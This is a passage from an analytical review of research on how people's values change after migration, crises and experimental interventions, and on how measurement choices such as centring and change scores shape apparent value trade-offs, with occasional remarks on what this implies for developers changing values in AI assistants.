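Two surveys can show that conformity rose and self-direction fell in the same people, but not in which order. Conformity may have risen first and pushed self-direction down, or self-direction may have weakened first and made it easier to conform. The change scores would be the same either way, or if something else caused both changes. With only two surveys, Bardi and colleagues also could not tell a lasting change from a passing fluctuation.

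More surveys of the same people would help establish which value changes first. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* describes a suitable method, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It estimates each person's usual level on two measures and then analyzes departures from those levels. Applied to values, it could test whether people who are more conformist than usual in one survey are less self-directed than usual in the next, rather than whether conformist people are generally less self-directed.

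The model needs at least three measurements per person, as *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* explains. Its researchers used four yearly assessments to separate lasting differences between patients from changes within each patient. None of the four samples from 2009 had enough surveys for this. Nine of the 13 child and adolescent samples did, as did part of the Dutch panel, but neither study tested whether a change in one value predicted a later change in another. One study in the childhood review found that values predicted later behaviour, with standardised effects of 0.15 to 0.36, but that is a link between values and actions rather than between one value and another.

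Even if one value clearly changed before another, that would not prove that the first change caused the second. The model removes the influence of anything that stays constant for a person, including things nobody measured, but not the influence of new events. If a strict new job raised conformity within weeks but lowered self-direction over a year, the data would show conformity changing first, even though the job caused both changes.

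## Migration, crises and other changes of circumstances

Moving to another country can change a person's job, language, neighbours and legal status within weeks. If circumstances shape values, the effect should be clearer in migrants than in pupils going through an ordinary school year. Migration also puts pressure on many values at once, and these pressures need not follow the pattern of the value circle.

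### Ingrian Finns before and after their move

*Personal Values Before and After Migration* (Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo, 2011) compared the values of 145 Ingrian Finns before and after they moved from Russia to Finland, in surveys about 19 months apart. Ingrian Finns descend from Finnish colonists who settled in what is now Russia's Leningrad region in the seventeenth century, and Finnish law gave them the right to move to Finland between 1990 and 2011. Few migration studies have scores from before the move, but researchers on the University of Helsinki's INPRES project collected them by surveying prospective migrants at language courses in Russia. On average, universalism and security had become more important to the migrants by the second survey, and power and achievement had become less important.

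These results partly fit the circle. If the ten values are equally spaced, universalism is directly opposite power and 144° from achievement, so both should fall when universalism rises. But security is also 144° from universalism, and the cosine rule predicts that it will fall by 0.81 times the rise in universalism. Security rose instead, while its neighbour, power, fell. If tradition and conformity share a position, universalism and security are 120° apart, and the predicted fall in security is smaller.

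The two rises may have had separate causes. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014), Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues attribute the migrants' concern for security to feeling less secure as migrants. They argue that the migrants didn't pick it up from the Finns, who don't rate security especially highly. That would make the rise in security an effect of deprivation, which doesn't explain the rise in universalism.

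Security doesn't always rise after a move. *The Dynamics Of Changes In Value Attitudes In The Process Of Emigration* reports that security fell from 2.5 to 1.1 in 18 months among migrants to Russia, while conformity and stimulation, which should conflict, each rose by about two points. Only 32 people completed the study, and shifts this large are hard to believe.

The averages also hide how differently the Ingrian Finns changed. Any two migrants' patterns of change shared only 2% of their variance (a correlation of about 0.14), so one person's changes were almost no help in predicting another's. Yet changes in different values went together in a pattern that resembled the usual structure of values, as they did in the four samples from 2009.

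Some of the change may have come from expecting to migrate rather than from the move itself. According to Lönnqvist, Leikas and colleagues (2015), in *The Mixed Blessings of Migration*, the project's first survey took place in April and May 2008 and the second between October 2009 and April 2010, about half a year after the move. People therefore spent most of the 19 months between the surveys still in Russia, learning Finnish and preparing to leave.

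### The rebound after two years

When Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo surveyed the migrants again about two years after the move, the changes in their values were fading. This is the clearest case of adults' values rebounding after a change of circumstances, and it happened while the migrants were still living in Finland, without a return to their old conditions.

The values may have come back down because the migrants felt secure again once they had settled. Their well-being gives this only limited support, since neither measure rose and then fell as the values did. Life satisfaction had risen by the first survey after the move and then levelled off, while self-esteem fell throughout. Another possible explanation is that the move only brought some values to mind for a while.

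Dropout can make a value appear to rebound. The project surveyed 225 people in Russia, some of whom may never have moved. It reached 155 people half a year after migration, 133 at two years and 85 at three. Suppose the migrants who felt least secure also valued security most, and they were the ones who stopped answering. The average importance of security would then fall at the next survey even if nobody's score had changed. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only people who answered every survey, but their results then describe only the people who stayed in the study.

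### Choosing a setting that fits

People also choose many of their circumstances. If police officers value conformity highly, the job may have changed them (socialisation), or people who already valued conformity may have joined the police (selection). A survey of serving officers can't distinguish the two. Bardi and colleagues therefore studied three transitions that people had chosen to make, following participants from the start of each.

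The first group was 81 police trainees in England, who were surveyed in their second week. Nine months later, 39 of them answered again. Compared with 912 British people of similar age, the trainees already valued conformity and power more and self-direction less. By the second survey they had worked alongside experienced officers and carried out some police duties, but none of the ten values had changed significantly. Conformity had fallen by 0.17 points and self-direction had risen by 0.10, the opposite of the changes expected from socialisation. With only 39 people, though, the researchers could reliably detect only changes of at least moderate size.

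The second study compared 131 psychology students with 65 business students at the start of each of their three years at an English university. In the first year, psychology students already rated benevolence and universalism about half a point higher and power 1.19 points lower. None of these values changed significantly in either group over the next two years. The researchers also surveyed 107 prospective students, 8 to 11 months before their courses began, and found similar gaps. This is strong evidence of selection, because the gaps existed before university teaching could have caused them.

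Some of the psychology students' other values did change. By the third year, stimulation and hedonism had risen by about 0.2 points and conformity had fallen by 0.1, which fits the circle, but security had also risen slightly, which doesn't. Students considering a career in management tended to value power more than before. They might have changed their plans because their values had changed, or the other way round.

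The third study followed Polish migrants to Britain. Of the 418 who answered a survey within three months of arriving, 151 stayed in Britain and completed two more surveys over the next 18 months. The table compares national averages for people aged 20 to 40, then shows how the migrants differed on arrival from people in Poland and how they changed afterwards. All scores are centred. The last column comes from a longer version of the questionnaire.

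| Value | Britain minus Poland | Migrants on arrival minus Poland | Migrants' change over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +0.24 | +0.17 | +0.15 |
| Stimulation | +0.21 | +0.47 | −0.03 |
| Hedonism | +0.62 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Achievement | No clear difference | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| Power | −0.26 | −0.73 | +0.34 |
| Security | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.06 |
| Conformity | −0.68 | −0.49 | +0.01 |
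| Tradition | −0.27 | −0.44 | +0.07 |
| Benevolence | +0.28 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Universalism | No clear difference | +0.02 | +0.04 |

Poland and Britain differ on eight values, and on six of them the migrants already differed from people in Poland in the British direction. Only self-direction and power then changed significantly. The migrants ended up valuing self-direction more than people in Britain do, which is more than fitting in would require. The researchers suggest that the migrants may have overcompensated in trying to fit in, or may have found more opportunities to be independent and so come to care more about independence.

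The Polish migrants came to value power more after arriving in Britain, even though British people value it less than Poles do. They had arrived valuing power less than people in either country, so the rise brought them closer to the British average, and Bardi and colleagues count it as socialisation. It could also be a rebound, because power fell among the Ingrian Finns after they migrated, and if moving had the same effect on the Poles, the later rise would be a return to normal. The two explanations can't be told apart without scores from before the move.

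Conflicting values barely moved. In the first nine months, power rose by 0.20 points, while benevolence didn't change and universalism rose by 0.02. The falls were mainly in stimulation, hedonism and conformity, none of which is opposite power. The 18-month figures need more caution because rises and falls in centred scores should roughly balance, but the rises in the last column add up to 0.79 and the falls to 0.09. The final scores therefore look about 0.07 too high for every value. Correcting for that would leave power up by about 0.27 and self-direction by about 0.08, with conflicting values down by at most 0.06. All these figures are group averages, so they don't show how individuals changed.

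Bardi and colleagues conclude that values adapt more when a transition changes more parts of life, because people can still pursue a value in the parts that stay the same. A police officer who values independence, for example, can pursue it in hobbies. The results of their three studies fall in the order this idea predicts, but the studies also differed in sample size, age group and the values involved.

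### Country of birth and country of residence

Circumstances seem to have more influence in a much larger comparison. *Value Adaptation to a New Social Environment* (Rudnev, 2013) analyzed 11,220 European Social Survey respondents who lived in one of 34 countries but had been born in another. Migrants born in Poland live in many countries, and migrants living in Germany come from many countries, which makes it possible to estimate the influence of the country of birth and the country of residence separately.

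Country of residence accounted for 12% of the variation in migrants' openness to change and 14% in conservation, while country of birth accounted for 2% of each. The gap was smaller for self-transcendence (6% and 2%) and self-enhancement (5% and 2%). Rudnev also used the average values of each country's natives to predict the migrants' values. Migrants scored 0.77 points higher on openness for each additional point in the natives' average in their country of residence, but only 0.29 points higher for each additional point in the average in their country of birth.

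Rudnev concluded from such results in the published version, *Value Adaptation Among Intra-European Migrants* (2014), that values are highly likely to change after people emigrate. But each migrant answered only once, so the data can't show whether anyone's values changed. In the Polish study, for example, a single survey on arrival would have found migrants who resembled British people in several respects, and researchers could easily have attributed to life in Britain differences that existed within three months of arrival. Rudnev acknowledges that migrants may choose countries that suit their values.

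Rudnev's main reply is that over 90% of the sample moved before the age of 15, when their families usually made the decision. But the rule for estimating age at migration appears to be faulty. As the paper describes it, a 45-year-old who arrived three years ago would count as having moved in childhood. The interviews could also exaggerate the new country's influence, because migrants and natives mostly answered in the same language. The language itself may have shifted the scores, as with the Chinese participants who gave more individualistic answers in English.

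One of Rudnev's checks bears directly on spillover, which would occur if, for example, living in a country where people prize self-enhancement raised or lowered migrants' other values. After Rudnev accounted for how much natives cared about a given value, natives' other values added almost nothing to predictions of migrants' scores on it. Each of the migrants' values seems to match the same value among natives. This doesn't rule out compensatory change, because countries high in openness tend to be low in conservation anyway, which leaves little for a second value to explain.

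### Shocks that nobody chose

Studies of sudden events largely avoid self-selection, because people don't choose to live through them. But researchers rarely have scores from just before the event, and they often survey different people before and after it. Comparing these cohorts can show that a population's average shifted, but detecting a trade-off within individuals requires measuring the same people repeatedly.

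The attacks of 11 September 2001 interrupted a study of values in Finland. In *Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident*, Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova compared matched samples from before and after the attacks, with 419 adolescents in one study and 222 university students in the other. Adolescents questioned the day after the attacks rated security higher than those questioned before them. In two later samples, security ratings were back near the previous level. Stimulation, which conflicts with security, was rated lower after the attacks. Students also rated security higher after the attacks, and a later group's ratings were closer to the earlier level.

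The rise was too fast to have come from repeated conflict, so the news probably just brought safety to mind. Daily life in Finland had hardly changed, so the rebound probably happened because people paid less attention to the threat, rather than because old conditions returned.

*Changes in Young Europeans' Values During the Global Financial Crisis* (Sortheix, Parker and colleagues, 2019) compared 54,931 people aged 16 to 35 in 16 countries, using seven surveys from 2002 to 2014. After the crisis began in 2008, tradition was 0.08 standard deviations higher, security 0.06 higher and conformity a barely detectable 0.03 higher. Self-direction was 0.10 lower, hedonism 0.08 lower and stimulation 0.06 lower. These shifts are all small, but they match the opposition between conservation and openness in the value circle.

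The other axis fits less well. Benevolence rose by 0.25 standard deviations, about four times as much as security, while its neighbour universalism did not change. Sortheix and colleagues had expected benevolence to rise because people turn to family and friends in hard times, and universalism to fall because they have less to spare for strangers. They had also expected insecurity to make power and achievement more important, but found no general rise. A developer who treated security as the target value and applied the cosine rule would have missed the rise in benevolence, which was the largest change.

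Self-direction fell by 0.14 standard deviations in countries where governments spent little on social welfare, and by a statistically insignificant 0.03 where they spent a lot. The rise in security did not depend detectably on welfare spending. If people had cared less about independence because they cared more about safety, the two changes should have been large in the same countries. The pattern fits better with people losing interest in independence where they had less chance of achieving it.

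In countries with low welfare spending, power, achievement and conformity jumped after the crisis and then fell back, while the rises in security, tradition and benevolence seemed to persist until 2014. Sortheix and colleagues did not test whether values returned to normal sooner where the economy recovered sooner.

These results may also reflect differences between generations more than changes within individuals. People aged 16 to 35 were born between about 1967 and 1986 in the 2002 sample and between about 1979 and 1998 in the 2014 sample, so most birth years in the earliest sample are missing from the latest. Average values could have shifted because younger people replaced older ones, even if no individual's values changed. The researchers also treated the crisis as reaching every country at the same time, which left no unaffected country for comparison. The shifts stayed much the same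 after they controlled for unemployment and income. They take this as a sign that a general feeling of uncertainty mattered more than personal hardship, but the shifts would also have stayed the same if something other than the crisis had changed young Europeans' values.

Schwartz and Bardi compared Eastern and Western Europe and found that citizens of countries that had been communist for decades held values suited to life under communism. Few people choose the regime they grow up under, so selection is a less likely explanation than it is for police recruits or migrants. But there were no comparable scores from before communism, and the countries may already have differed then.

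If communism did produce the difference, those values outlasted it, at least for a time. The Ingrian Finns' values had started to return within about two years, even though their new circumstances continued. The length of exposure may explain the contrast, since someone who has lived under one system all their life has had far longer to adapt than a recent migrant. The contrast also means that knowing whether the new conditions last is not enough to predict whether human values will rebound.

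## Experiments that change one value on purpose

Unlike migration or a crisis, an experiment can target a single value. Researchers choose the value, try to change it in a randomly assigned group of people, and compare them with a control group. This is much closer to what developers would be doing if they changed one value in an AI assistant.

### Rokeach's self-confrontation procedure

The best-known method is Rokeach's self-confrontation procedure. Participants rank a list of values and then receive feedback suggesting that they rank one value too low for people as competent or moral as they believe themselves to be. They later rank the values again. If Rokeach's theory is right, they move that value up to relieve their dissatisfaction with themselves.

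According to Maio and colleagues, the procedure has produced changes that lasted more than six months. Other researchers have used it to shift values, attitudes and behaviour often regarded as hard to change, in areas including prejudice and HIV risk. But this research focused on the value the feedback targeted. As far as Maio and colleagues knew in 2009, nobody had tested whether the other values moved as the value circle predicts.

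### Changes in values that the feedback didn't mention

They ran this test with 175 students at Cardiff University and excluded nine who had become suspicious. Each student first ranked 16 values, four from each of the circle's four groups. The self-transcendence values, for example, were loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace.

The researchers then showed four groups of students an invented average ranking by others at their university. Each group's version put a different set of values in the top four places. The students compared this ranking with their own, read a short description of people who hold the top four values, and explained in writing why their fellow students might hold them. A fifth group, the control, memorised terms from a passage about memory instead.

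Finally, everyone ranked a different set of 16 values, again four from each group. The self-transcendence values were now forgiveness, honesty, social justice and broad-mindedness. The table shows how many places each group of values rose or fell, on average, between the two rankings.

| Values promoted by the feedback | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
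| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

When the feedback promoted self-transcendence, the students ranked other self-transcendence values 2.34 places higher and self-enhancement values 2.60 places lower. Their rankings of openness and conservation values did not differ significantly from the control group's. In the other three versions, the promoted values rose by 2.3 to 2.7 places, the opposite values fell by 1.8 to 2.5, and the two unrelated sets of values stayed close to the control group's rankings.

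The second list matters because students might have moved equality up just to match their classmates. They had no such guide for honesty or wealth, and the researchers told them that nobody had studied this second set of values in students. The invented ranking also gave students no reason to lower the opposite group most. That group's values had an average place of 10.5, and the unrelated groups averaged 10 or 11, so a student who copied the ranking would have lowered all three groups by similar amounts.

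The students could still have been trying to fit in. The self-transcendence description presented Cardiff students as caring about everyone's welfare, including that of people who live differently from them. Students could fairly easily guess from this what such people would think of social justice, and perhaps of wealth. Some may have worked out what kind of person their classmates admired and answered as that person would.

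The students never ranked the first 16 values again, so the experiment doesn't show how much the values named in the feedback changed. The rise of 2.34 places is spillover to compatible values that the feedback didn't mention. Without a measured gain in the target value, we can't divide the other changes by it, as Chen and Shen do for language models. The similar size of the rises and falls doesn't help to estimate k in the cosine rule either, because if one group in a ranking rises and two stay still, the fourth must fall by the same amount.

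The students ranked the values again in the same session as the feedback, so repeated conflict in daily life had no time to push the opposing values down. It was also too soon to tell whether the changes lasted. Rokeach's procedure had produced lasting change in earlier work, but it's unclear whether changes in unmentioned values would last as long. Those changes could also grow if, as Daniel and colleagues suggest, other values shift later to restore coherence.

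The experiment can't confirm Rokeach's explanation either. The researchers only asked the students how satisfied they were with their rankings as a whole, so the answers don't show whether dissatisfaction with particular values caused the changes. All the participants were students at one British university, and 139 of the 175 were women.

### Reminders of a value and behaviour

In four more experiments, Maio and colleagues tested whether priming, which reminds people of a value without trying to change it, affects their behaviour. In two, students unscrambled sentences that contained words for a value, and in the other two they memorised such words. Control groups did the same with neutral words, such as names of furniture.

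The second experiment measured modesty by asking students to compare themselves with the average student on 20 good traits and 20 bad ones. The researchers linked modesty to tradition because tradition includes humility and accepting one's lot. In the third, students worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons, and the researchers noted how soon they asked for another pen or used the cleaning wipes. The fourth measured curiosity by the share of unknown quiz answers that students wanted to learn more about. In the fifth, students searched for hidden words for five minutes and then said how long they would help with future research without pay.

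| Behaviour measured | Matching value | Conflicting value | After matching words | After neutral words | After conflicting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have fewer faults than average (lower is more modest) | Tradition | Stimulation | 109.6 | 116.6 | 121.4 |
| Cleaning up early (1 to 4) | Security | Self-direction | 3.21 | 2.84 | 2.30 |
| Curiosity about answers (0 to 1) | Self-direction | Security | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
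| Words found (standardised) | Achievement | Benevolence | 0.71 | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Time volunteered (standardised) | Benevolence | Achievement | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.73 |

The results in every row are in the predicted order, but several of the differences are weak. The reminders affected how students rated themselves on bad traits but not on good ones. In the cleanliness and curiosity experiments, which had about 20 students per group, the two reminder groups behaved significantly differently from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that saw neutral words.

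The fifth experiment gives the best evidence of a trade-off. Achievement words raised word-finding by 0.88 standard deviations over the control group and lowered volunteering by 0.60. Benevolence words raised volunteering by 0.98 and lowered word-finding by 0.37, though this last difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Either behaviour could have risen without the other falling, which is not possible when values are ranked. But these effects are very large for a short memory task, which is a reason to replicate them before relying on them.

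None of the four experiments reminded people of an unrelated value, so they tested only half of the circle's prediction. They also measured behaviour, not how important people considered their values. A student who volunteers after memorising "helpful" and "honest" may hold the same values as before, with one of them temporarily in mind.

### Can other researchers reproduce priming effects?

None of the five experiments seems to have a published direct replication. The fifth borrowed its word search from a 2001 study by John Bargh and colleagues, in which words such as "succeed" helped people find more words. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) repeated that study with 98 people and found no effect, and the averages went in the opposite direction. A second attempt, with 66 people, added a five-minute delay, which Bargh's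 team had found to strengthen the effect, and also found no effect. *The automated will*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat Bargh's study.

Social priming studies in general have also replicated poorly. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of 49 findings about how incidental cues affect thoughts, attitudes or behaviour. Only 17% produced a significant effect in the original direction. Of the 18 replications that included an author of the original study, 12 succeeded, and the average effect across all 18 was 0.40 standard deviations. None of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.03).

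Defenders of priming argue that it depends on details of the setting that other teams may fail to reproduce. A 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues concluded that the effect is real even after corrections for bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no correction fully removes the bias created when researchers mainly publish successes. The independent replications seem more informative here, because an effect that appears only for its discoverers is of little use for forecasting.

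Large collaborations have also struggled to reproduce individual findings. *A multi-site collaborative study of the hostile priming effect* cites a 2018 project in which several laboratories closely followed a classic 1979 experiment and found an effect of nearly zero. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) explains how such problems went unnoticed in research on whether words about old age affect behaviour. Psychologists looked at an effect's direction and not its size, so they interpreted weak or missing effects as evidence that priming worked only under certain conditions.

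This record casts serious doubt on the four priming experiments but has little bearing on the first experiment, which used invented feedback about participants' classmates, followed by a written explanation of their values, rather than an incidental cue. That experiment still needs its own replication, preferably with ratings instead of rankings.

### Other interventions and how long they lasted

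Few other experiments can show whether a change in one value spreads. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 14 articles with 25 experiments, all based on Schwartz's theory. Most of the experiments aimed to strengthen self-transcendence. Five measured a single value, either equality or freedom, and three more measured only self-transcendence values, so these eight could not have detected a change in a conflicting value.

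The reviewers name three articles in which the intervention also affected values opposite the target. One was the Cardiff study. In another, Döring and Hillbrink (2015) showed German teenagers scenes from the film *Into the Wild*, while a comparison group played a puzzle game. Among those who watched the film, stimulation, self-direction and universalism rose, the last by 0.40 standard deviations, and conservation fell by 0.53. But the film follows a young man who abandons a conventional life, so it may have lowered conservation directly.

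In the third experiment, Bain, Kashima and Haslam (2006) told 143 Australian students that a value, such as obedience or power, was either part of human nature or a product of society. Students rated the value as more important than its opposites when told it was part of human nature, and less important when told it was a product of society. They rated values only after reading the description, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from a fall in the opposing values.

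Other results in the review fit the circle less well. Pictures of Western culture led Chinese students to rate both openness and self-enhancement higher, by 0.40 standard deviations, although the circle treats these two groups of values as unrelated. Both are associated with the individual, so the pictures may have brought both to mind without either affecting the other. In a simulated space mission, four volunteers lived in a sealed habitat for 180 days. Their benevolence rose and their universalism, its neighbour on the circle, fell, both by about two standard deviations. Four people are too few to establish much, and there was no control group, but this was the only large effect in the review.

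In the other studies that reported effect sizes, the effects were small to medium. Russo and colleagues warn that failed experiments may have gone unpublished, so the typical effect could be even smaller. They found only two articles with evidence on whether changes lasted.

*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) describes a 30-minute programme designed to strengthen benevolence. Students read evidence about the benefits of focusing on others, went through a checklist of helpful acts, described a time when they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence matters. They were given no invented feedback. The control group did similar exercises about how flexible personality is.

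Across three experiments with 142 students in the United States and Israel, the programme raised benevolence and made students more willing to volunteer. Russo and colleagues put the effect on values at 0.53 standard deviations immediately afterward and 0.43 after four weeks. That is encouraging for such a short programme, but the four-week figure comes from an experiment with only 58 people. The reviewers also don't list this work among the studies that moved opposing values, so it is better evidence for a lasting rise in the target value than for lasting compensatory change.

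The other article with a follow-up, by Hirose (2004), involved 140 female students in Japan, who imagined how they would feel if they achieved each value on a list. Many values became more important to them straight afterwards, but three months later the increase remained for only three: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. The first two belong to universalism and the third to security, which are not neighbours on the circle, so compatibility doesn't explain why all three lasted. Russo and colleagues suggest that Japanese politics at the time may have kept justice and order in people's minds, which would mean that something outside the experiment determined which changes lasted.

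### Testing the advice to campaigners

The Common Cause Foundation already advises charities on the assumption that appealing to one value strengthens related values and weakens opposing ones. It contrasts intrinsic values, such as generosity and self-expression, with extrinsic ones, such as wealth and status. On this view, a charity that promotes recycling as a way to save money could weaken the concern for nature that the charity relies on.

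*Summary of published research*, which Sanderson and McQuilkin compiled for the foundation's toolkit, describes an experiment in which 322 American students answered questions about their national identity. Those who first read that Americans were known for generosity, self-expression and family values recommended a smaller ecological footprint for the country, though the text did not mention the environment. Sanderson and McQuilkin call this a "bleed-over" effect.

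Another experiment fits both halves of the advice. People who had read about the environmental benefits of car-sharing later recycled 83% of their waste paper, compared with 39% in a control group and 15% among those who had read about saving money. But each group had only about 12 people. In a trial of signs offering drivers a free tyre check, 11 people took a flyer when the sign mentioned the environment, seven when it gave no reason, five when it mentioned safety and none when it mentioned money. This order also fits the advice, but the numbers are tiny.

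These experiments mostly measured what people did soon after an appeal, not whether their values had changed. In one exception, 112 students looked at pictures of either nature or buildings. Those who saw nature came to care more about intrinsic goals and less about extrinsic ones, at least in the short term. This is the kind of spillover the advice depends on.

Other results on the list go against it. In one experiment, students who had completed power-related words such as "boss" and "authority" kept less money for themselves, even though power conflicts with concern for others. Sanderson and McQuilkin acknowledge that this seems "conspicuously anomalous". In another, students judged arguments for a value such as creativity. Appeals to a compatible value persuaded them more than appeals to an unrelated one, but appeals to a conflicting value were not significantly less persuasive than those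 to an unrelated one. This supports appealing to compatible values, but not the claim that conflicting values hinder persuasion.

The summary also slightly overstates the fifth Cardiff experiment's evidence that strengthening a value weakens its opposites. Sanderson and McQuilkin say that benevolence words significantly reduced success at the word search compared with neutral words, but this was the difference that did not reach statistical significance.

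The toolkit's most ambitious claim is that repeated appeals to a value are likely to make it more important to people in the long term. Bardi and Goodwin's theory also predicts this, but the experiments on the list are mostly short-term, as Sanderson and McQuilkin admit. In 2022, Russo and colleagues still left the effect of repeating an intervention to future research. The best evidence for a lasting change in a target value comes from the benevolence programme, whose students spent half an hour recalling their own behaviour and arguing for the value, which takes much more effort than reading a slogan on a poster.

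## How much of the pattern comes from the way values are measured

The Cardiff students ranked their values, so when one group of values rose, others had to fall. Most other studies of value change have a weaker form of this constraint. Some of the falls in conflicting values may therefore come from how the questionnaires are scored.

### How a rise in one score lowers the others

The Australian adults made best-worst choices, which have much the same effect as rankings. A respondent who picks conformity as the most important value in a set of six cannot also pick any of the other five as most important in that set. The average changes that Bardi and colleagues report for the Australians' eleven values add up to exactly zero.

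A person's value ratings can all rise together, but not after researchers centre them, which means subtracting the person's average rating from each score. Suppose a pupil rates each of ten values at 4 in September, then in June rates conformity at 5 and the other nine at 4 again. Her average rises from 4.0 to 4.1, so her centred scores for those nine values fall from 0 to −0.1, although she rated them the same both times.

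| Value | September rating | June rating | September, centred | June, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 4 | 5 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Each of the other nine | 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.1 |

Her scores now imply that she cares slightly less about nine values, including tradition and security, which are compatible with conformity, but she gave the same answers about all nine. In the Dutch panel, universalism likewise rose only relative to other values.

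Researchers still have good reasons to centre. The pupil might raise all ten ratings by half a point in June, and centring would correctly show that her priorities had not changed. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, explain that a general tendency to agree with questions inflates positive correlations and weakens negative ones. Without centring, this tendency could hide a real conflict between values.

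### What centring would produce by itself

It is possible to work out how strongly centred scores would be correlated if the values had nothing to do with each other. Suppose *k* values change independently and by similar amounts. After centring, each person's changes add up to zero, so the variance of that total is also zero. The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances of all the pairs, each counted twice. If every centred change has variance *v* and every pair has covariance *c*, then:

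kv + k(k − 1)c = 0

The correlation between any two centred changes is therefore *c/v* = −1/(k − 1). This is −1/9, or about −0.11, for ten values and about −0.33 for the four broad groups, so dividing the circle into fewer groups builds in a stronger negative correlation.

A correlation of −0.11 between changes in conformity and changes in self-direction would therefore not be evidence of a trade-off. Among the Australians, changes in the nature part of universalism correlated at −0.09 with changes in security, almost exactly the −0.10 expected if the eleven values were unrelated.

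Centring also affects how much of the variation two dimensions capture. After centring, any nine of the ten scores determine the tenth, so the scores vary along only nine dimensions. If the values change independently, each dimension captures a ninth of the variation, and two capture 22%. Bardi and colleagues found that two dimensions captured 33% to 36%.

Chance correlations account for part of the gap. By a rough calculation, they would raise the 22% to about 25% for the 811 pupils and to about 30% for the two student samples. The pupils' 36% is well above 25%, but the students' 33% and 36% are only slightly above 30%.

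The order of the values is stronger evidence. Ten values can go around a circle in 181,440 orders, and if every pair had a correlation of −0.11, no order would be more likely than another. Yet all four samples gave an order close to Schwartz's. Steinmetz and colleagues note that multidimensional scaling, the technique behind the second set of maps, is biased towards circles. That bias could explain the round shape but not the predicted order.

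### Which values fall, and whether they fall at all

One objection is that centring forces some values to fall. Bardi and colleagues reply that nothing forces the falls to occur in the conflicting values.

The Cardiff rankings support this reply. The four groups were equal in size, so when one rose 2.34 places, the other three had to fall by an average of 0.78. If the ranking alone had produced the falls, the three groups should have fallen by fairly similar amounts.

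| Promoted group | Its rise | Even share of the fall | Change in the conflicting group | Average change in the two unrelated groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −0.78 | −2.60 | +0.13 |
| Self-enhancement | +2.33 | −0.78 | −2.49 | −0.10 |
| Openness | +2.40 | −0.80 | −1.76 | −0.40 |
| Conservation | +2.74 | −0.91 | −2.17 | −0.19 |

The conflicting group took most or all of the fall every time. The even share is only a benchmark, because a value drops when another overtakes it, which depends on where both started. But starting places can't easily explain why each group fell by about 2.5 places when the feedback promoted the other. If self-transcendence values had mostly started above self-enhancement values, they would have overtaken few of them when promoted. If self-transcendence values had mostly started below, promoting self-enhancement would have had little effect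 on them.

The reply is convincing about which values fall, but it doesn't establish how far they fall, or even that people care less about them than before.

| Group of values | Raw change, first person | Raw change, second person | Centred change, both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Self-enhancement | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Self-transcendence | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Openness | −1 | 0 | −1 |

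Two people can have identical centred scores when one has come to care less about openness and the other cares about it as much as before but more about everything else. A ranking would not distinguish between them either. This difference would matter to developers who train an assistant to value conformity, because in the second case the assistant would be as inventive as before whenever conformity was not at stake.

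Bardi and colleagues add that their second analysis used changes in rank, which centring doesn't affect. That is true, but ranks have the same limitation. They also ran a program for testing circular models on both centred and uncentred changes. They called the results promising, but the program produced errors in the three smaller samples. Bardi and colleagues don't report how the uncentred changes were correlated, which would be the most direct evidence on whether gains in one value went with losses in its opposites.

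### Errors in the change scores

Change scores are also less reliable than the scores they come from. Subtracting one survey from another removes much of what is stable about a person but keeps the errors from both. If the two surveys are equally reliable and their scores are equally spread out, then:

reliability of change = (reliability of each survey − test-retest correlation) / (1 − test-retest correlation)

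Reliability here means the share of the variation that is not error. Bardi and colleagues estimated it with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how strongly answers to the questions about one value correlate. They report the highest and lowest alphas for three samples, and the last column of the table shows the formula's result for each.

| Sample | Value | Alpha | Test-retest correlation | Estimated reliability of change |
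|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Achievement | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Pupils | Tradition | 0.47 | 0.66 | Below 0 |
| Students, one year | Hedonism | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Students, one year | Security | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Students, three months | Universalism | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Students, three months | Self-direction | 0.56 | 0.64 | Below 0 |

Reliability can't actually be negative, so the negative results probably arise because alpha underestimates it when a few questions cover a broad value. Tradition, for example, includes both religion and humility. The figures are therefore rough, but even the best of them imply that about half of the measured change is error.

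Random measurement error mostly makes trade-offs look weaker, so the real ones could be considerably stronger than those in the data. For example, if the true correlation between changes in two values is −0.60, and the change scores have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the expected observed correlation before any centring is −0.60 × √(0.5 × 0.2), or about −0.19.

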